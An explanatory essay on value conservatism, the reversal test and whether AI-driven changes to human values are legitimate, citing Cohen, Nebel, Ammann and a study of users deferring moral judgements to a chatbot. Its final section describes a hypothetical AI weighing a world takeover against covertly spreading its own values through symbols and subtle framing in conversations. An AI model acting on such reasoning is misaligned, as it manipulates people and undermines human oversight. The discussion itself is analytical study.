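Cohen also thinks people can have reason to keep an object because of their own relationship to it, as many people treasure a wedding dress. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book in which the essay appears, adds a third reason, that people should accept some things as they are and not try to shape everything. None of these reasons is absolute. Cohen thinks it can be right to accept a good enough replacement, though people should still regret what they have lost.

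Nebel compares this attitude to love. In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job may love his new children just as much, but they don't make up for the deaths of the first ones. He had reason to want his existing family to survive, even if a replacement family would have equal or greater value.

Conservatism about value can answer the reversal test directly. If changing a parameter in either direction would damage something valuable that already exists, that explains why both changes are bad in some respect. Nebel says this only partly rescues critics of cognitive enhancement, because the reason to preserve existing ways of life may be weaker than the reasons to make people more intelligent.

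Suppose a town has volunteers who settle disputes between neighbours. Their work is worth 10, and an AI service would be worth 12. If a practice gets an extra 3 for already existing, the volunteers' total is 13 and the town should keep them. If the AI service would be worth 20, the town should switch, with some regret. In another town that has used the AI service for generations and cherishes it, the service is worth 12 plus the extra 3, for a total of 15, and the town has no reason to replace it with volunteers.

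The two towns can therefore reasonably prefer opposite arrangements. Nebel discusses a model by Tversky and Kahneman in which people's preferences depend on where they start. Nobody in either town holds both preferences at once, so nobody is being inconsistent. If we asked critics of AI to imagine that the new practice already existed, they might prefer it for the same reason. That would show status quo bias in Nebel's sense, but not necessarily a mistake.

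Cohen thought the reversal test didn't apply to his view, because Bostrom and Ord deal only with how good the consequences are. Nebel disagrees. He imagines that you could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Fewer people would die if you took it, but a world in which you don't kill your mother may be better overall, partly because you have acted rightly. Similarly, a world in which people preserve valuable things may be better partly because they had reason to preserve them.

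### Is it existence or history that matters?

Pugh and colleagues suspect that many of Cohen's examples depend more on a thing's history than on its existence. They imagine that Michelangelo makes the *Eve* without harming the *David*, then immediately announces that he could turn the *Eve* into something even better. Destroying the *Eve* seems much less objectionable than destroying the *David*, although both statues exist. The difference seems to be that people have admired the *David* for centuries.

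*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) similarly argues that people who judge actions by their consequences can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of value. It allows that we may still have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to create new ones. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) distinguishes three versions of conservatism and finds problems with two, so even its defenders don't agree on why existing things deserve special treatment.

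If history is what matters, critics of AI can defend a centuries-old practice without having to give equal protection to a habit that people picked up from a chatbot last year. But they also have a weaker case for protecting many of the norms that AI might change, because those norms are quite recent. The custom of answering a message within a day, for example, has far less history behind it than the *David*.

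Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's conservatism about value doesn't support a sweeping objection to human enhancement. It may support enhancements that preserve valuable human features, and it may restrict how people carry enhancements out. A later paper, *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement*, agrees that Cohen's view isn't enough by itself, but suggests adding the idea that people may reasonably be partial to humanity. A critic of AI could use this idea to argue that people may prefer human ways of life to equally valuable ones that AI would bring, much as parents may favour their own children. How much partiality is reasonable is controversial in both cases.

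### Which norms and institutions deserve protection?

Nebel uses "things" broadly to include practices, traditions and institutions such as the University of Oxford, so the view can apply to much of what AI might change. But Cohen restricts it to things that are valuable in themselves, and many norms are valuable only for what they achieve. Driving on a particular side of the road is one example. If everyone could switch sides without any trouble or expense, nothing worth keeping would be lost. By contrast, many parents would refuse a machine that told better bedtime stories than they do, because they value the practice as well as the stories.

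People disagree about which things belong in which group. Nebel mentions Coca-Cola. In 1985, the company replaced its drink with one that had done much better in blind taste tests, but people objected so strongly that it later brought back the original. Nebel doesn't think the drink was valuable for its own sake, but some Americans may have seen it as part of their culture. People could make a similar claim about almost any familiar habit that AI threatens. To make the claim plausible, they should be able to say what is valuable about the habit besides its familiarity.

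It is also harder to say what counts as preserving a norm than what counts as preserving a statue. English courts have used juries for centuries, and admitting women to them changed the practice without ending it. A jury that asked an AI to summarise the evidence might still be a jury, while one that merely approved an AI's verdict would be a jury only in name. Conservatism about value gives a reason to object to letting an AI decide the verdict, but hardly any reason to object to letting it summarise the evidence.

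Conservatism also doesn't protect slavery or a caste system, because it gives reasons to preserve what is valuable. As Nebel remarks, keeping an unjust state preserves something bad. A slave owner can't appeal to the long history of slavery, since that history gives people no reason to cherish it.

Mixed cases are harder. Cohen said he wouldn't want to remove all of humanity's bad features, such as envy, even if genetic manipulation could do it. He conjectured that some bad traits are part of what makes human beings the particular valuable creatures they are. By contrast, an old university that favours the children of its former students could drop this rule and still be the same university, much as English juries survived the admission of women. To defend the rule on Cohen's grounds, someone would have to show that removing it would destroy something valuable, and that this loss matters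 more than the unfairness to other applicants.

Sometimes people may have to change one valuable thing to preserve another. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher applies Cohen's view to a society's present set of values, which he calls its evaluative equilibrium, and argues that biomedical enhancement may be essential to maintain it. For example, a society that values personal achievement might have to enhance its members if machines would otherwise surpass them at everything they are proud of. Another conservative might prefer to restrict the machines and leave human bodies alone. Conservatism about value gives reasons for both policies, so people would have to decide whether they care more about their achievements or their unaltered bodies.

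Like transition costs, this reason gradually comes to support the new state instead of the old one. If parents let a machine tell the bedtime stories and families come to love the practice, a conservative fifty years from now will have reason to defend it against any replacement.

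## Does it matter how the change is brought about?

Suppose a company secretly makes people kinder by adjusting its chatbot. Someone who thinks people should be kinder may still object, because nobody agreed to let the company change their character. Objections to manipulation, to people's dependence on chatbots or to the power of a few companies are also often about how a change is brought about rather than the change itself.

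These objections fall largely outside the reversal test, because Bostrom and Ord designed it to check judgements about consequences. They leave open that there may be moral constraints, which forbid some acts even when the results would be good. They mention but mostly set aside the view that a state of affairs is worse if someone broke such a constraint to bring it about. On that view, one of two equally kind countries could be worse because a company had deceived its people into kindness. Nobody could discover this by asking whether more or less kindness would be better.

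People also object to manipulation because of its effects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many ethicists regard manipulation as harmful in itself, since manipulated people don't control their own behaviour, but manipulative AI content could also erode public trust in information. A critic may have both reasons without separating them. Bostrom and Ord, for example, say it is sometimes hard to tell whether the bioethicist Leon Kass objects to the effects of enhancement or to the mere fact that someone is exercising control. Cases like the secretly improved chatbot help to separate the two reasons, because the effects are good by assumption.

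### How much control is too much?

If a critic thinks that too much control has bad consequences, the reversal test does apply. Some opponents of heritable genetic changes say the changes would give the living too much control over future people. Bostrom and Ord point out that parents already have a lot of control over their children. They choose when and with whom to have children, may have embryos screened, and decide how to raise their children. Someone who thinks more parental influence over children's traits would be bad should therefore say whether less would be good. Michael Sandel seems to think it would, so his view may pass the test.

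Advertisers, broadcasters and recommendation systems were shaping public values long before chatbots. We can likewise ask someone who objects to AI companies doing this whether those earlier influences should be weaker than they are now.

A critic who says yes passes the test. They aren't defending the world before AI, and they would presumably support limits on advertising to children or on how many television stations one company can own. They should also consider companies' total influence. Suppose that recommendation systems have an influence of 40 on some scale, and that people then move half the time they spend on those systems to chatbots. If the influence of recommendation systems falls to 20 and chatbots add 15, the total has fallen from 40 to 35, so chatbots have improved matters by the critic's own standard.

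A critic who says no has to explain why companies have about the right amount of influence today. They might reply that advertisers and broadcasters speak in public, where rivals and journalists can contradict them, while a chatbot talks to each person in private and only a few companies supply most chatbots. This is a good reason to treat chatbots differently, but it concerns privacy and concentration rather than the amount of influence, so the critic should apply the test to those as well. Personalised advertisements are already hard for outsiders to see, and a few companies own a large share of the press in many countries. A critic who would like both to change passes the test, but otherwise they still have to explain what is so good about the present arrangement.

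In Sandel's case, giving parents less control over their children's genes leaves more to chance. But when companies have less influence over people's values, much of that influence goes to other people, such as relatives, teachers, priests and politicians. A critic who wants companies to have less should therefore say who should have more. Many would choose parents, because parents usually care about their children. This reason does not depend on parents having exactly the right amount of influence now.

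### What makes a change in values legitimate?

The researcher Nora Ammann argues in a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem*, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She calls a change legitimate if it comes about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new values are better. This distinction is useful because people who disagree about which values are better may still agree that nobody should use certain methods to spread them.

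In one of Ammann's examples, jazz bores Daniel, but he suspects that he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz too, after she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Since both end up with the same taste, whatever is wrong with Elsa's change must lie in how it happened. Ammann thinks the main difference is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Her third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system shows them many videos about it. She finds this case ambiguous, because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley hadn't gone looking for jazz either, and the company's commercial aims helped determine what they saw.

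Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, examine people who make decisions with AI support, such as doctors and hiring managers. They hold that self-government requires competence, meaning the mental abilities needed to decide well, and authenticity, meaning that the values people act on are their own. They admit that philosophers disagree about what makes a change in values authentic, but propose that people must at least be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits their most important commitments.

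AI can make this condition hard to meet. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment with a slanted writing assistant, only 10 percent of participants noticed the slant when it matched their own opinion, and only 30 percent when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues also describe a study by Vicente and Matute in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. They made more errors than people without help, and still did after the researchers took the AI away. The study measured errors rather than values, but it shows that people can keep a bias they picked up from an AI.

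*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds a distinction between persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, and manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional weaknesses. Together, these accounts suggest four marks of a legitimate change: people can become aware of the influence, can resist it, get reasons they can assess, and endorse the change on reflection. Ammann calls her account provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education. This is a demanding test because children acquire many of their first values in ways that lack most of these marks.

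### Would ordinary upbringing pass?

Children learn what counts as rude or shameful largely by imitation, and neither they nor their parents may notice it happening. Buijsman and colleagues' condition is more lenient, since it only requires that people could become aware of the change. An adult can look back and see where their ideas about good manners came from. But if it is enough that someone could find out, even a secretly adjusted chatbot might pass, because an employee could reveal the adjustment twenty years later. A more useful requirement is that those who exercise the influence don't conceal it. Most parents would admit that they want their children to be honest. A company that trains a chatbot to encourage certain values could publish them, so that users at least know what to look for.

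Resistance is even harder for children, who can't leave their family and are usually required by law to go to school. An adult can close a chatbot's window, so by this standard chatbots do better than schools. However, people who have relied on a chatbot for years may find it hard to manage without it. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses after relying on AI systems, and something similar could happen to people who always ask a chatbot what is right. The ability to stop isn't always necessary for a change to be legitimate. If a man who wants to give up drinking asks a clinic not to let him leave for a week, the change seems legitimate because he chose the restriction himself.

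Parents also use praise, a stern voice and their own example to teach a two-year-old not to hit people, long before the child can follow an argument about it. A child who asks for the reasons at twelve can usually get some. Chatbots, by contrast, often give plenty of reasons, but the persuasion experiments suggest that people can't tell which of the claims are false. Being able to check those reasons with a week in a library does little to protect someone during a ten-minute conversation.

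Most people endorse much of their upbringing on reflection, but they judge it with values that it gave them. Elsa might endorse her love of jazz for the same reason. Since later approval of a value is weak evidence that the change was good, it helps to ask people separately whether they approve of the method. Elsa could still love jazz but wish that nobody had drugged her. Many adults are glad that their parents praised them for telling the truth, and some who value discipline are still angry that their parents beat them. Approval of the method therefore distinguishes good upbringing from bad better than the other marks do, though a thorough enough cult could also change which methods its members approve of.

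Someone who applied all four marks strictly would have to reject much of the way children are ordinarily raised. More plausibly, children are a special case. They start without settled values, so adults can't simply leave their values alone, and good parents help them become able to disagree. An adult who asks a chatbot about a quarrel already has values, and we can expect the chatbot to show those values more respect.

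A critic should still apply the same standard to old and new influences on adults. If they condemn chatbots for influencing users who don't notice it, but don't object to product placement in films, they may be excusing product placement because they are used to it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the comparison explicit by proposing limits on how far and how quickly an AI system may shift a person's preferences relative to a reference path. In education, that path might be what would happen with a human tutor. This prevents people from demanding more of an AI tutor than of a human one, but it also makes any faults of human tutors part of the standard.

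Such limits also restrict the amount of change, not the method. If the limit is 10 units, a chatbot that secretly moves someone by 5 stays within it, while one that openly convinces them with a sound argument to move by 20 exceeds it. Someone who cares about legitimacy would probably object more to the secret influence.

Ammann also claims that AI shouldn't prevent legitimate changes. A manager who reads job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the company should have been looking for people like her. If an AI system rejects everyone who doesn't meet the existing criteria, the manager never sees the application and keeps their old values. The system has removed an opportunity for the manager's values to improve, which a critic who only looks for changes caused by AI would miss.

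### Moral judgements in chatbot conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of illegitimate influence in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed conversations where such influence was unlikely to be an issue, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries and did not read users' conversations. On a separate set, more than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

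The researchers count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. For example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. They know the forest is ecologically important, but during a conversation with an AI they come under pressure, without realising it, to put economic needs first. The researchers add that pressure in the other direction would be just as bad.

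A conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion, which they define as users handing moral judgements over to the AI. The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Potential for distorted value judgements | What the user does | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion about values | 1 in 70 conversations |
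| Moderate | Regularly has the AI decide what is right, for instance whether they are a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI and may trust no other guidance | 1 in 2,100 |

If a chatbot had a hundred million conversations a day, the researchers' illustrative figure, about 48,000 of them would be severe. In typical cases, users asked whether they were in the wrong or should leave their partner. The chatbot called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the users what to do, and they seldom disagreed.

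Anthropic stresses that these users asked for the verdicts and so were not passive victims of manipulation. They knew they were getting moral advice from an AI, and they could have stopped. The conversations therefore have two of the marks of legitimacy, at least on the surface, but often lack a third, since users accepted the verdicts without assessing the reasons. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deference isn't always a problem. Patients depend on doctors for information and treatment, which creates a potential for harm, but whether harm follows depends on what the doctor does. Similarly, a friend who says plainly that someone's partner is abusive would get a worse rating on this scale than one who only offers several perspectives, even if the first friend is right.

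In the week's conversations, the researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgements had become distorted. But they could detect distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, so they would have missed users who didn't notice that their values had shifted.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs up than average. Conversations with signs that a user's values or actions had actually been distorted got fewer, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret as a sign. Users' approval during a conversation is therefore poor evidence that an influence is legitimate, and a company that trains its chatbot to get good ratings could encourage people to hand over their judgement. However, in a test with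 360 artificial prompts, a scoring model of the kind companies use in training did not much favour or discourage answers that encourage this.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but it may be because different people had begun to leave ratings. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and it looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow anyone's values over time.

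The study's standard is each person's own authentic values, not the state before AI. Someone who changed their mind about almost everything after talking to a chatbot would not count as disempowered if the new judgements were true to their values. But a person might count even if their opinions had stayed the same since 2020, if a chatbot had talked them out of a change they were about to make for their own good reasons. The study therefore doesn't favour the status quo, but authentic values are harder to identify than past ones. Suppose a woman says that she values loyalty, and leaves her husband after a chatbot calls him abusive. The chatbot may have overridden her values, or her husband may have spent years teaching her to call submission loyalty. Researchers could ask what she believed before she used a chatbot, but they would also need to know how she came to believe it.

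### If an AI argued openly for its own values

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, Katja Grace suggests that an AI with strange values might do better to promote them straight away than to hide them until it could take over the world, as people often imagine it would. Her example is an AI that wants red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag with this pattern for some popular cause, or introduce an emoji or a slang word that people would pick up.

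Her argument compares expected gains. An AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over the world can expect to get 0.1 percent of the future by trying. If it could reliably win 1 percent by persuading people, that would be worth ten times as much. This assumes that the AI values 1 percent of the future at a hundredth of the whole. An AI that cared only about complete control would still prefer to attempt a takeover.

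Grace thinks AIs that follow this strategy would be much easier to notice than AIs that hide their aims. But they could start earlier, before any AI was capable of taking over. At worst, people might lose nearly everything they now value, though she doesn't think this loss is inevitable. If people enjoy using the new symbols and the AI enjoys seeing them, both sides gain. One reader replied that the outcome depends on how much the AI wants. An AI that is satisfied with a few stripes can live alongside people with other interests, but one that wants everybody to spend all their time making stripes can't. Grace says she hasn't thought the idea through at length.

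Some of the methods she lists are not very open. A system that talks to billions of people could publish an essay in favour of stripes, but it could also subtly take the value of stripes for granted in every conversation, or imply that elites admire them. People can recognise the essay as an attempt to persuade them and argue with it, but they may never notice that the system is assuming stripes are valuable.

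If the AI uses only honest essays, states its goal and leaves people free to ignore it, its influence could have all four marks of legitimacy, and people might still object. They could object to the result, a world full of stripes, or to any single participant in a debate having so large an audience. To apply the reversal test to the second objection, we can ask whether today's most influential broadcasters and authors should have smaller audiences. Saying yes would be consistent with the objection. Those who say no could reply that even the most popular author can't hold a billion conversations at once and answer each reader's doubts individually. That would justify treating the AI differently, but it would apply equally to an AI that used its audience to defend the values people already have.
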